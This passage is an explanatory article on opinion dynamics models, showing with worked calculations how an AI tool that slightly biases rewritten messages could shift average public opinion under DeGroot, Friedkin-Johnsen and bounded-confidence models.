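# Opinion dynamics models with AI intermediaries between people

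## Opinion models and the places an AI can take in them

Opinion dynamics is the study of how people's views change as they hear one another's, and how this shapes public opinion. The subject has roots in social psychology and statistics, and physicists, economists and computer scientists now work on it too. Its models are deliberately simple. Each needs a way to represent an opinion, a description of who listens to whom, a rule for how people revise their opinions after hearing others, and an account of the eventual outcome.

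Researchers have recently added language models to opinion models, where they edit, draft or explain the messages passing between people. If a language model tilts many of those messages slightly in the same direction, public opinion might move slightly, a lot or hardly at all, depending on the opinion model.

### The parts of a model

The simplest format for an opinion is a yes or a no, as in a referendum. *Opinion dynamics*, a review of the field by Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2025), lists many others, including the five-point survey scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", the 0-to-10 scale of the European Social Survey, and the continuous interval that many theoretical models use, from 0 (fully against) to 1 (fully in favour). A number like this leaves out most of what people ordinarily mean by an opinion, including the reasons for it. Starnini and colleagues point out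 that traditional models have largely ignored opinions expressed as text. This is awkward for studying an AI that rewrites posts, because someone has to convert each rewritten post into a number before a numerical model can use it.

The rest of this section uses an example with three people. Ann and Cal do not know each other, but both know Ben. Ann's opinion starts at 0.20, Ben's at 0.40 and Cal's at 0.75, so the average is 0.45. Each person splits their attention equally among the people they can hear, including themselves. Ann gives half her weight to herself and half to Ben, Cal does the same, and Ben gives a third to each of the three. The influence matrix, W, is a table of these weights with one row per person, and every row sums to 1. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, use this same network to illustrate a model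 by the social psychologist French, one of the earliest of its kind.

French's updating rule is averaging. At each step, everyone replaces their opinion with the weighted average of the opinions they hear:

new opinion of person i = sum over all j of W(i,j) × current opinion of person j

Ann's first update is therefore half of 0.20 plus half of 0.40, or 0.30. Repeating the rule gives the following.

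| | Start | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 3 steps | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.20 | 0.300 | 0.375 | 0.408 | 0.443 |
| Ben | 0.40 | 0.450 | 0.442 | 0.443 | 0.443 |
| Cal | 0.75 | 0.575 | 0.513 | 0.477 | 0.443 |

The three reach consensus slightly below their starting average of 0.45 because Ben, who began below that average, is in the middle and has the most influence. Proskurnikov and Tempo calculate each person's "social power", the share of the final opinion that comes from that person's starting opinion, as 3/7 for the person in the middle and 2/7 for each of the other two. The average opinion can therefore drift without an AI, so an AI's effect has to be measured as the difference between two runs of the same network, one with the AI and one without.

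Stubborn people can also prevent consensus. If Ann stays at 0.20 and Cal at 0.75, Ben settles halfway between them, at 0.475. Most people are presumably somewhere between never changing their opinion and giving their starting opinion no special weight. Modellers represent this with a stubbornness parameter, λ, the weight a person gives their starting opinion at every step. With λ = 0.3, a person's new opinion is 30% their starting opinion and 70% what they have just heard.

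### Intermediary, extra source, selector

The updating rule uses the opinions people hear, a list of whom they hear them from, and the weight they give each opinion. An AI can change any of these.

An AI intermediary changes opinions as they pass between people. For example, Ben writes something, a language model rewrites it, and Ann reads the rewritten version. *AI-Mediated Communication* (Hancock, Naaman and Levy, 2020) named this arrangement and defined it as communication between people in which a computational agent modifies, augments or generates messages on a communicator's behalf. The definition excludes voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa, which don't speak for another person, and the ranking of news feeds, which supports communication only indirectly.

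Those two exclusions are the other places an AI can take. An AI that people consult directly is an extra source. In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (Grisold and Schneider, 2026), simulated people discuss a controversial statement over several rounds and may also consult a language model in each round. Each person's memory stores the model's answer and the answer of the human they talked to as separate items. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examines a similar practice on X, where users call on the AI assistant Grok in the middle of a public conversation thread and Grok replies under its own name.

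A selector changes who sees each message without changing the message itself. In the three-person network, if a feed stopped showing Cal's posts to Ben, one entry of W would become zero. Research on selectors is older and more extensive than research on AI intermediaries. However, according to *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (2025), there are still few efforts to join recommender systems and opinion models in a single loop.

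An AI intermediary differs from an AI that gives its own view because its influence depends on how much people trust the sender. Ann can decide how seriously to take a chatbot when she asks for its view, but if a chatbot has adjusted Ben's post, she gives the post the weight she gives Ben, because as far as she can tell he wrote it. Hancock and colleagues observed that such tools commonly operate without disclosure and that the recipient presumably takes the message to be the sender's own work. They also cite spellcheckers as a precedent, since readers kept blaming writers for spelling mistakes even after the software became partly responsible for them.

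A writer's review before the text goes out is a rather weak safeguard against slight changes in the opinion it expresses, because writers often endorse the AI's version. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs on political propositions, then edit an AI-generated version of each until it reflected their opinion. The writers changed the AI's text only 23% of the time. They preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they explained that the AI's version expressed their opinion better.

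There is some evidence on the other side. In one experiment that Hancock and colleagues describe, people whose conversations went badly held their partners less responsible if an AI had been suggesting the replies. In another, readers trusted Airbnb hosts less when they suspected that an AI had written the profile. Ann therefore gives the edited message as much credit as she gives Ben only if she doesn't know about the AI's editing or doesn't think about it.

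### Two deployed features

LinkedIn offered the best-known tool on the sender's side, a button that returned an improved version of a member's draft post. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026), whose model supplies most of the notation below, opens with an imagined case of this type. Somebody writes that AI "might be a useful tool" for personalising education, and the tool returns an exclamation about embracing AI's potential and revolutionising education for every student. They post the new version because it reads better.

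At the end of July 2026, LinkedIn said it was removing its AI writing tool and replacing it with a proofreader meant to preserve the user's voice (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *LinkedIn adds a 'seems like AI slop' button*). The tool had been available for more than two years, but LinkedIn's chief executive, Ryan Roslansky, had acknowledged a year earlier that not many members were using it, apparently because they did not want to sound like a machine (Shibu, 2025, *LinkedIn's AI Writing Tool Isn't as 'Popular' as the CEO Thought*). Yet Quiroz-Gutierrez also cites an analysis by the detection company Pangram that flagged 40% of long LinkedIn posts as fully AI-generated. If both are right, many people were using AI tools outside LinkedIn to write their posts, and the number of people with access to a platform's own tool is a poor guide to how many messages pass through an AI.

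Switching to proofreading does not settle the matter either, since Röttger and colleagues cite evidence that language models change a text's meaning even when told to correct only its grammar. Other platforms still offer heavier editing. Social Media Today describes options in X's post composer for shortening a draft, "fixing" its facts or giving it a different personality.

X's "Explain this post" works on the receiver's side and leaves the post as its author wrote it. A reader who wants background presses a button, and Grok supplies context. In the version that Tsirtsis and colleagues reconstructed from X's published instructions, this context is three one-sentence bullet points. They treat the feature as the same kind of mediation because the context shapes what the reader takes the post to be saying. The case is less clear than post improvement, since the reader has asked for Grok's help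 and knows who is answering. The reader may therefore take some of what Grok adds as Grok's opinion rather than the author's, which would make Grok an extra source. A later section covers their audit of this feature.

### From an edited post to a number

To put an intermediary into a model, Tsirtsis and colleagues introduce an AI transformation, f. It takes the opinion x that a sender holds and returns the opinion f(x) that the receiver perceives after the AI has handled the message. With no AI, f(x) = x. The simplest transformation that does anything is linear:

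f(x) = mx + (1−m)ν

The neutral point, ν, is the one opinion that the AI leaves unchanged (f(ν) = ν). The AI moves every other opinion towards ν by a fixed fraction of its distance from ν. This fraction, 1−m, is the pull.

One set of values will serve for comparing models: an average starting opinion of 0.45, a neutral point of 0.80, and m = 0.98. These are illustrative. Nobody measured them on a platform, and they describe a public that leans slightly against something and an AI that leans clearly in favour of it but edits with a very light hand, covering only 2% of the distance. Ann, Ben and Cal already average 0.45, so they can show what this does:

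| | Opinion held | Opinion perceived | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.20 | 0.212 | +0.012 |
| Ben | 0.40 | 0.408 | +0.008 |
| Cal | 0.75 | 0.751 | +0.001 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.457 | +0.007 |

The bottom-right figure shows the one-off bias, which is the average change the AI makes to people's starting opinions in a single pass, before they influence one another. For a linear transformation, the bias depends on those opinions only through their average. Here it is (1−m) × (ν − average) = 0.02 × 0.35 = 0.007, or 0.7 points on a scale of 0 to 100, which a reader is very unlikely to notice in any one post.

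These figures apply when everyone's messages pass through the AI. The adoption share, φ, is the fraction of people whose messages do. If φ were 0.6 and adopters had the same average opinion as everyone else, the average message would shift by 0.0042.

Under the linear rule, an AI intermediary can be mathematically identical to an extra source within a single averaging step. Suppose Ann gives half her weight to Ben, and the AI handles Ben's message. Her next opinion is the same as if she gave 49% to Ben's true opinion and 1% to a stranger who always says 0.80. Tsirtsis and colleagues call this stranger an "invisible neighbor". The two arrangements differ in who sets the weight. Ann chooses how much to listen to a chatbot she consults, but she never chose to give the stranger any weight, and its 1% comes out of what she gives to Ben.

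A tilt of this kind is a directional bias because it favours the same side of the issue whoever is writing. The linear rule is a slight exception, since it lowers opinions that are above the neutral point ν, moving someone at 0.95 to 0.947. But ν is 0.80 and most people are well below it, so nearly everyone moves up.

Exaggeration is a different distortion, in which the AI makes each message more extreme on the writer's own side. Röttger and colleagues found something similar. Readers who did not know which paragraphs involved an AI rated the same writers' political opinions as 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale when the writers had AI assistance. If an AI pushed Ann's, Ben's and Cal's opinions 2% further from the midpoint of 0.5, they would become 0.194, 0.398 and 0.755. These changes are similar in size to those in the table, but they mostly cancel, and the average falls by just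 0.001. The two distortions cannot be told apart from a single edited post. The enthusiastic rewrite of the post about AI in education fits either, and one could find out which it was only by giving the same AI a sceptical post.

### What the example leaves open

We compare models by their amplification factor, which is the long-run shift in average opinion divided by the one-off bias. With a bias of 0.007, a factor of 1 would leave average opinion 0.007 higher than it would have been without the AI. A factor of 10 would raise it by 0.07, enough to move an average of 0.45 past the midpoint. The factor a model predicts depends on several assumptions that have little to do with the AI.

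Stubbornness most obviously limits the AI's influence, because people who hold on to their starting opinions take in less of whatever the AI has added. In some models, people also ignore anyone whose opinion differs from theirs by more than a confidence bound, ε. If ε were 0.3, Ann would disregard a chatbot that openly expressed an opinion of 0.80, but she would still listen to Ben and so take in the AI's edit of his post. The form of the opinion also matters. If people could perceive only a yes or a no, with the line at 0.5, this AI would change a message only if its sender's opinion was between roughly 0.494 and 0.5.

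A reader who knew m, ν and which messages the AI had altered could in principle correct for the bias and recover 0.40 from 0.408. Real readers may suspect a bias, but they don't know any of these things exactly. The example also assumes that the AI has the same neutral point for everyone, but people use different tools, and tools with opposite biases would partly offset each other.

Finally, the AI's effect depends on the number of exchanges. After one round of averaging in which the AI alters only the opinions people receive from others, Ann, Ben and Cal's opinions are on average about 0.004 higher than they would have been without the AI, which is less than the one-off bias. Any amplification has to come from repetition, but the models use steps of unspecified length, so a step could be an hour on a social network or a year of occasional conversation.

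## Averaging models and how a small bias accumulates

French described his averaging rule in 1956, and the statistician Morris DeGroot stated it in general form in 1974. Most researchers now call it the DeGroot model. People in this model have no attachment to their starting opinions, so a bias in the messages can keep accumulating as long as they keep talking. In 1990 Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added stubbornness to the model. When an AI intermediary in the network introduces a slight bias, stubbornness largely determines whether public opinion moves a long way or hardly at all.

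The figures below for the standard example (an average starting opinion of 0.45, a neutral point of 0.80 and m = 0.98) are new calculations from the published formulas, not results from any paper.

### Consensus in the DeGroot model

If x(t) lists everybody's opinions after t rounds, the DeGroot rule is

x(t+1) = W x(t)

Everyone is guaranteed to end up with the same opinion if the network is strongly connected and aperiodic, as Proskurnikov and Tempo define these terms. In a strongly connected network, a chain of influence leads from every person to every other. Aperiodic means that opinions cannot circulate in a fixed rhythm. Two people who each listen only to the other break this second condition, because they swap opinions every round forever. In a strongly connected network, one person who gives some weight to their own current opinion is enough to prevent such cycles, so in practice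 connection matters more. If a population contains two groups that listen only to their own members, each group can reach a different consensus, and people who hear both groups end up somewhere in between.

The consensus is an average of the starting opinions, weighted by social power. A person's social power is the sum of their listeners' social power, each multiplied by the weight that listener gives them. Ben, for example, gets half of Ann's 2/7, a third of his own 3/7 and half of Cal's 2/7, which adds up to 3/7. Being heard by many people therefore adds less to a person's power if nobody listens to those people.

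### A slight pull with nothing to resist it

Now suppose that every opinion passes through the AI before people average it. The rule becomes

x(t+1) = W [m x(t) + (1−m)ν]

Because every row of W sums to 1, averaging leaves ν unchanged. Subtracting ν from both sides gives

x(t+1) − ν = m W [x(t) − ν]

Each round averages people's distances from the neutral point, as it would without the AI, and then multiplies them all by m. Repeating this t times gives a simple result for each person:

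opinion after t rounds = mᵗ × (opinion without the AI) + (1−mᵗ) × ν

Since m is below 1, the first term shrinks to zero and everyone ends at ν, whatever they believed at the start. With m = 0.98, the remaining distance to ν halves about every 34 rounds. Ann, Ben and Cal, who would otherwise have settled at 0.443, are at about 0.508 after 10 rounds, 0.620 after 34 and 0.753 after 100. If everyone in a population has equal social power and the average starts at 0.45, it crosses the midpoint in the eighth round.

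If only 60% of the influence on each person passes through the AI, the effective pull falls from 2% to 1.2% per round. Opinions still converge to ν, but the distance to it halves about every 57 rounds. In a connected network, a single affected link is enough to bring everyone to ν. If the AI handled only Cal's messages to Ben, all three friends would still end at 0.80, although the distance would take roughly 240 rounds to halve.

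The amplification factor in the standard example is 0.35 divided by 0.007, or 50. In general it is 1/(1−m), so a weaker AI has a larger factor. An AI that moved messages only 0.1% of the way to ν would have a factor of 1,000, because the population would still eventually move 0.35. With m exactly 1, the AI would have no effect. Because the long-run prediction jumps like this between no bias and the slightest bias, it is a poor guide to what would happen over any realistic period.

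Where the average ends up also depends on how the AI changes messages. Suppose the AI added 0.007 to every message instead of moving it towards 0.80. The one-off bias would be the same, so measuring it alone could not distinguish the two rules. But with no neutral point to stop at, the average would rise by 0.007 a round and reach the top of the scale after about 79 rounds. The difference is small early on. After 10 rounds, the average has risen by 0.070 under the constant offset and by 0.064 under the linear rule.

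In *Consensus and Disagreement*, Banerjee and Compte (2022) prove a general result about this drift. In their model, people persistently mishear one another, for any reason, and opinions have no upper or lower bound. Under the DeGroot rule, opinions then almost always drift without limit. An error in one person's hearing is enough, because each time the others catch up with that person, the error moves the person ahead again. Errors in opposite directions prevent the drift only if they cancel exactly when weighted by each person's influence.

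### People who never change their minds

In the DeGroot model, the neutral point has the same effect as a person who influences everyone and never changes their own opinion. *Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent* (Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson, 2019) shows that a single such person can bring everyone else to their opinion, including in a variant where each person's opinion is a random yes or no.

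A real population presumably contains immovable people who disagree with each other. Acemoglu, Como and colleagues (2010) analyse this case in *Opinion fluctuations and disagreement in social networks*, where the stubborn agents could be leaders, parties or media sources. Everyone else meets others at random, one at a time, and moves part of the way towards the opinion of the person they meet. If the stubborn agents disagree, the others never reach consensus, and their opinions keep fluctuating. The long-run averages are still predictable, because each ordinary person's average is a weighted average of their neighbours' averages. For example, in a chain of four people whose ends stay at 0 and 1, the two in the middle average 1/3 and 2/3 over time, whatever their starting opinions.

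An AI intermediary's neutral point therefore acts as one fixed opinion among several, and the others limit how far it can move people. If Ann never leaves 0.20 and Cal never leaves 0.75, Ben settles at 0.475 without the AI and at about 0.485 when every opinion in his average passes through it. The AI's effect on him has fallen from a third of the scale to a hundredth, although its bias is the same, because Ann's and Cal's fixed opinions enter his average again every round.

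The AI has an advantage over most stubborn people because it reaches everyone directly. Acemoglu and colleagues show that human or media sources can come close to this in large networks where opinions spread quickly and relatively few links lead to stubborn agents. In these networks, each stubborn agent influences most of the population roughly equally, wherever that agent is located.

### Adding stubbornness

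Friedkin and Johnsen wanted to explain why groups often settle into lasting disagreement. Earlier models, they later wrote in a passage that Banerjee and Compte quote, "did not provide an adequate account of settled patterns of disagreement". In their model each person keeps returning to their starting opinion:

new opinion = λ × starting opinion + (1−λ) × weighted average of the opinions heard

In Ghaderi and Srikant's *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks* (2012), people revise their opinions in response to a penalty that depends on their neighbours' opinions, their own starting opinion and how stubborn they are about it. Stubbornness is then how much a person minds departing from their starting opinion compared with disagreeing with their neighbours.

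According to Wang, Xing and Johansson (2024), in *On final opinions of the Friedkin-Johnsen model over random graphs*, opinions settle even if some people are not stubborn, as long as each of them is connected to someone who is at least somewhat stubborn. Banerjee and Compte likewise prove that one such stubborn person stops the unlimited drift described above. If there is only one, however, everyone's long-run opinion depends on that person's starting opinion plus the accumulated error.

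Tsirtsis and colleagues put their AI transformation into this model. They assume that everyone is at least slightly stubborn and that the AI handles every opinion, and they prove three propositions about the linear rule.

The paper's first proposition is that opinions converge to a single set of long-run values. In each round, the largest remaining distance from those values is multiplied by at most m × (1 − the lowest stubbornness in the population). In the standard example, where everyone has stubbornness λ = 0.1, this factor is 0.882. Without the AI it would be 0.9, so the AI makes opinions settle slightly sooner. The proof does not extend to nonlinear transformations.

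The second proposition gives the shift in each person's long-run opinion. Write x* for the long-run opinions without the AI and x̃ for those with it, Λ for the table with people's stubbornness on its diagonal, I for the identity matrix, **1** for a column of ones, and C for (I−Λ)W. Then

x̃ − x* = (1−m) (I − mC)⁻¹ (I−Λ) [ν**1** − Wx*]

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The bracket is the gap between the neutral point and what each person would hear in the long run without the AI. Multiplying this gap by (1−m) and by one minus the person's stubbornness gives the AI's direct push on that person. The remaining factor, (I − mC)⁻¹, equals I + mC + (mC)² + … and adds the pushes that reach the person through neighbours, neighbours of neighbours and so on.

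When all the entries in the bracket have the same sign, the sign of a person's own entry determines the direction in which that person moves. This is the case in the standard example if nobody hears an average above 0.80. Tsirtsis and colleagues draw this conclusion without the condition, but it can fail when the signs differ. For example, someone whose friends average 0.81 gets a tiny direct push downwards, but will still move up if those friends are themselves being pushed up strongly enough for the indirect effect to be larger.

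### The amplification factor

The third proposition turns this into a single number for the population. It requires everyone to be equally stubborn and W to be doubly stochastic, meaning its columns sum to 1 as well as its rows. Everyone then receives as much total attention as they give, and all have equal social power. Tsirtsis and colleagues give the example of friends who influence each other equally.

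Under these conditions one can find the long-run average, a, without using matrices. The average opinion that people hear is simply the average opinion that people hold after the AI has altered it, so

a = λ × (starting average) + (1−λ) × [ma + (1−m)ν]

Without the AI, the average stays where it started. Solving for a, subtracting the starting average and dividing by the one-off bias gives

amplification factor = (1−λ) / [λ + (1−λ)(1−m)]

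In the standard example the results are as follows. The top row is the DeGroot model, which the proposition itself excludes.

| Stubbornness (λ) | Amplification factor | Shift in average | Long-run average | Share of final opinion that comes from ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.350 | 0.800 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 33 | 0.233 | 0.683 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 7.6 | 0.053 | 0.503 | 15% |
| 0.3 | 2.2 | 0.016 | 0.466 | 4.5% |
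| 0.5 | 0.98 | 0.007 | 0.457 | 2.0% |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.003 | 0.453 | 0.8% |

Even 1% stubbornness removes a third of the DeGroot model's shift. At 10%, the shift is still seven or eight times the bias that the AI introduces in a single pass, just enough to move the average opinion past the midpoint. At 70%, the shift is less than half of the single-pass bias.

The last column shows the long-run effect of the "invisible neighbor." When λ = 0.1, the stranger who always says 0.80 gets only 1.8% of each person's attention in a round, yet accounts for 15% of their final opinion. We can see why by tracing a small piece of Ann's final opinion back to its source. There is a 10% chance that it came from her own starting opinion, in which case the trail ends. Otherwise it came from a message. There is then a 2% chance that the AI put it there, and the trail ends at the neutral point. If not, it came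 from the sender, and we trace the sender's opinion back in the same way. Each message in the trail gives the AI another chance to have been the source. The amplification factor is the average number of messages in a trail, which is 7.6 here. Acemoglu and colleagues use the same kind of backward tracing to find which stubborn agent an opinion came from.

Amplification occurs when the factor exceeds 1, which happens when m(1−λ) is greater than λ, or equivalently when λ is below m/(1+m). Since m is less than 1, this threshold is below one half, and in the standard example it is about 0.495. People who give half or more of their weight to their starting opinions therefore dampen the bias of any AI that follows the linear rule, however strong or weak it is.

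A large amplification factor can accompany a small effect. With λ = 0.1, an AI that moved messages only 0.1% of the way to ν would have a factor of 8.9 but shift the average by just 0.003, while one that moved them halfway would have a factor of only 1.6 but shift the average by 0.286. With lower adoption, where only 60% of the influence on everyone passes through the AI, the one-off bias is smaller, at 0.0042, and the factor measured against it rises from 7.6 to 8.1, but the shift falls from 0.053 to 0.034. A reported factor is therefore of little use without the one-off bias, and this includes the factors of up to 8.9 in the network simulations by Tsirtsis and colleagues.

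As the pull weakens, the factor approaches an upper limit of (1−λ)/λ, which is 9 for λ = 0.1 and 2.3 for λ = 0.3. A constant offset has exactly this factor, as long as opinions do not reach the ends of the scale. With λ = 0.1, an offset of 0.007 would therefore shift the average by 0.063, compared with 0.053 under the linear rule. With λ = 0.3, the shift would be 0.016 under either rule. The shape of the transformation thus makes little difference to a moderately stubborn population, although it determined where a DeGroot population ended up.

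Banerjee and Compte derive the same ratio from a model of mishearing, in which a persistent error has the same effect as shifting a person's starting opinion by (1−λ)/λ times the error. In their model, people who want accurate final opinions would choose no stubbornness if communication were perfect, but with any transmission error they would all choose some, because it limits how much error builds up. Even small errors would lead people to put substantial weight on their starting opinions, though less than would be best for the group, partly because each person ignores how their own openness passes errors on to others. The chosen stubbornness rises further when people can slant the opinions they share in one direction. If people responded to AI editing in this way, λ would increase with the bias, and calculations using estimates of λ from before the AI arrived would overstate the amplification.

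### How much the two conditions matter

Small departures from equal social power have fairly little effect on the result. Ben has more social power than Ann and Cal, so the third proposition doesn't apply to them. Calculating their long-run opinions directly with λ = 0.1 shows that the AI raises their average by 0.054, compared with 0.053 from the formula. When everyone is equally stubborn, the share of the final opinion that comes from ν is the same for every person in every network. The network affects only how much of the remainder comes from each person's starting opinion.

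The exact pattern of links may also matter less in large populations. Wang and colleagues generate networks at random and show that, as the networks grow, final opinions concentrate around those on the average network, provided the stubborn people are well connected. Their result is for networks with two-way links and no AI, so it is only suggestive here.

The assumption that everyone is equally stubborn matters more. Suppose that half of the population has λ = 0.1 and the other half has λ = 0.5, with the same starting average in both halves. If everyone hears everyone equally, the factor is 2.2, the same as if everyone had the average stubbornness of 0.3. If the two halves never talk to each other, the factor is 7.6 for the open-minded half and 0.98 for the stubborn half, which averages to 4.3 for the whole population. Separating the halves nearly doubles the shift because the open-minded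 people no longer hear from the stubborn people who would have limited their shift. Researchers therefore can't predict the shift from average stubbornness alone.

### Comparison with a biased news outlet

An openly partisan newspaper or broadcaster can have the same long-run effect as an AI intermediary. *The Impact of External Sources on the Friedkin-Johnsen Model* (Out, Tu and colleagues, 2024) adds one or two media outlets to a social network. Each person gives one unit of weight to their own starting opinion and, in the simplest case, one unit to each of d friends. They give an outlet β times that total, and the outlet's opinion stays fixed.

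If everyone has the same number of friends and a single outlet reaches them all, the average moves towards the outlet's opinion by the fraction

β(d+1) / [β(d+1) + 1]

Without an outlet, someone with nine friends gives a tenth of their weight to their starting opinion, so λ = 0.1. Adding an outlet that always expresses the opinion 0.80 and gets just under 2% of people's attention (β = 0.018) moves the average 15% of the way to 0.80, or by 0.053. The AI produces the same shift in the standard example, so the mathematics of averaging gives intermediaries no special power. They differ from outlets in that people can choose how much attention to give an outlet.

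The outlet's influence depends on its opinion never changing. Out and colleagues also consider an outlet that starts with a biased opinion but updates like everyone else. Its total effect on the population's opinions cannot exceed its own starting opinion, so in a population of 1,000, an outlet starting at 0.80 could raise the average by at most 0.0008. An AI model with a fixed neutral point is like the outlet that never updates.

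If two outlets on opposite sides each reach half of the people, the average opinion in the model stays the same, although individuals' opinions change. If one outlet reaches more people than the other, the average shifts toward that outlet's side in proportion to the difference in reach.

A campaigner could also work through people already in the network. Ristache, Spaeh and Tsourakakis (2025), in *Countering Election Sway*, look for a small set of people who, if they became completely stubborn, would move the median opinion and so perhaps flip an election. They find such sets in many real networks. But finding the best set, or even approximating it, is computationally intractable, and they assume the manipulator knows the whole network. A biased intermediary doesn't need that knowledge, because it reaches all its users anyway.

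### Whether the AI also alters people's own opinions

In the update rule of Tsirtsis and colleagues, the AI transformation applies to every opinion that a person averages, including their own current opinion if W gives them some weight on themselves. Ann, for instance, gives half of her social attention to herself, and under this rule she perceives her own opinion of 0.20 as 0.212.

This could be realistic if she writes with the AI's help and comes to believe what it wrote for her. It is less plausible if the AI only explains other people's posts to her. The difference doesn't matter in a network where nobody gives weight to their own current opinion. For the three friends, however, the shift in their average with λ = 0.1 falls from 0.054 to 0.033 if the AI alters only what they receive from others.

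Tsirtsis and colleagues do not treat this case separately, but their derivation is easy to adapt. Let s be the part of people's social attention that they give to themselves, the same for everyone. If the AI leaves this part alone,

amplification factor = (1−λ)(1−s) / [λ + (1−λ)(1−s)(1−m)]

With s = 0.5, the factor falls from 7.6 to 4.1 for λ = 0.1, from 2.2 to 1.1 for λ = 0.3, and from 0.42 to 0.21 for λ = 0.7. Amplification also stops at a lower level of stubbornness, about 0.33 instead of 0.495. A population with λ = 0.4 would therefore amplify the AI's one-off bias under the original rule but dampen the same bias under this one.

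### How many rounds there are

All of the factors above are for the long run, and people may stop discussing an issue well before then. Under the conditions of the third proposition, the shift after t rounds is the long-run shift multiplied by 1 − [m(1−λ)]ᵗ. The standard example then gives these shifts in average opinion:

| Rounds | λ = 0 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.3 | λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
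| 5 | 0.034 | 0.025 | 0.013 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.064 | 0.038 | 0.015 | 0.003 |
| 20 | 0.116 | 0.049 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| Long run | 0.350 | 0.053 | 0.016 | 0.003 |

The largest predicted shifts take the longest to develop. A stubborn population completes nearly all of its small shift within five rounds, while one with λ = 0.1 completes less than half of its larger shift. After five rounds, the DeGroot model and the model with λ = 0.1 differ by only 0.009, compared with 0.297 in the long run, so which of the two is correct matters less for a short-lived controversy. Some amplification still occurs early. With λ = 0.1 or 0.3, the shift already exceeds the one-off bias in the second round.

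For issues that last for years, it matters more whether people's starting opinions stay fixed, as the Friedkin–Johnsen model assumes. Out and colleagues explore an alternative in which discussion happens in periods, each long enough for opinions to settle. People's opinions at the end of one period become their starting opinions for the next.

In their model the outlets also move, each placing itself a fixed percentage above or below the current average. If one outlet reaches more people than the other, the average keeps moving in its direction until that outlet reaches the end of the scale. Out and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, the number of periods this takes does not grow with the size of the population, though it can still be large. For example, if everyone has nine friends, β is 0.1, the outlets place themselves 20% above and below the average, and the upper one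 reaches 60% of people, a population starting at 0.45 would need about 31 periods.

An AI with a fixed neutral point would not move opinions all the way to the end of the scale, but resetting people's starting opinions removes most of the protection that stubbornness offers. In each period the average opinion covers a fixed share of its remaining distance to ν, given in the last column of the earlier table. The distance halves about every 4 periods with λ = 0.1, every 15 with λ = 0.3 and every 81 with λ = 0.7. Everyone eventually arrives at 0.80, as in the DeGroot model. Stubbornness only slows the shift if people return to their opinions from the end of the last debate, and it limits the total shift only if they keep returning to their opinions from before the AI arrived.

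## Models in which people ignore distant opinions

In a bounded-confidence model, people ignore any opinion that differs from their own by more than the confidence bound, ε, whereas in an averaging model they give weight to everyone they are connected to, however much they disagree. Weisbuch, Deffuant and colleagues suggest in *Interacting Agents and Continuous Opinions Dynamics* (2001) that people might refuse to engage because of conflicting interests, social pressure or a failure to understand each other. A confidence bound protects people from an AI that openly expresses a distant opinion, but much less from one that slightly biases messages from people they already agree with.

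### How camps form

In the model of Hegselmann and Krause (2002), in *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence*, everyone updates at the same time:

new opinion of person i = plain average of all opinions within ε of person i's opinion, including their own

People still average opinions, but the influence matrix W now changes from round to round because their opinions determine whom they listen to. An example is a group of six people with evenly spaced opinions and a bound of 0.2. Their average opinion is 0.45, as in the standard example.

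| Round | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 | Person 5 | Person 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000 | 0.180 | 0.360 | 0.540 | 0.720 | 0.900 |
| 1 | 0.090 | 0.180 | 0.360 | 0.540 | 0.720 | 0.810 |
| 2 | 0.135 | 0.210 | 0.360 | 0.540 | 0.690 | 0.765 |
| 3 | 0.173 | 0.235 | 0.370 | 0.530 | 0.665 | 0.728 |
| 4 | 0.259 | 0.259 | 0.327 | 0.573 | 0.641 | 0.641 |
| 5 | 0.282 | 0.282 | 0.282 | 0.618 | 0.618 | 0.618 |

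At the start, everyone listens to their immediate neighbours, so a chain of influence connects all six. The people at the ends hear only opinions closer to the middle and move inwards. By round 3, persons 1 and 2 are both close enough to pull person 3 down, while persons 5 and 6 pull person 4 up. The two people in the middle are then more than 0.2 apart and stop listening to each other. The split is permanent because nobody in either camp listens to anyone in the other.

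Hegselmann and Krause ran the same process with 625 random starting opinions. A bound of 0.01 left 38 separate opinions, a bound of 0.15 left two camps, and a bound of 0.25 produced consensus.

In the Deffuant–Weisbuch model, people meet in random pairs. If their opinions differ by less than the bound ε, each moves towards the other by a fraction μ of the difference, where μ is at most one half. Otherwise, neither opinion changes. Camps form in this model too. Weisbuch and colleagues found that the number of camps is roughly the whole-number part of 1/(2ε), so a bound of 0.2 typically gives two.

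*Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* (Lorenz, 2007) compares the two models. When opinions start evenly spread, group averaging leads to consensus if the bound is above about 0.19, while pairwise meetings need a bound of nearly 0.3. Pairwise meetings also leave small groups of outliers at the extremes. When everyone has the same bound, pairwise meetings never change the average opinion, because the two people move by equal amounts in opposite directions. Group averaging can change it unless the starting opinions are symmetric, as they are in the table. An AI's effect on the average is therefore easier to isolate in the pairwise model.

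### An AI that states its own opinion

The simplest way to add an AI to these models is as a source that always expresses the same opinion and influences only people whose own opinions are within their bound of it. Hegselmann and Krause studied such sources, which they call constant signals, in *Opinion dynamics under the influence of radical groups, charismatic leaders* (2015). A constant signal could also represent a group of radicals who never change their minds, or a leader who counts for as much as several ordinary people. They found that a more intense signal may have less effect, and that adding radicals may reduce the number of ordinary people who become radicalised.

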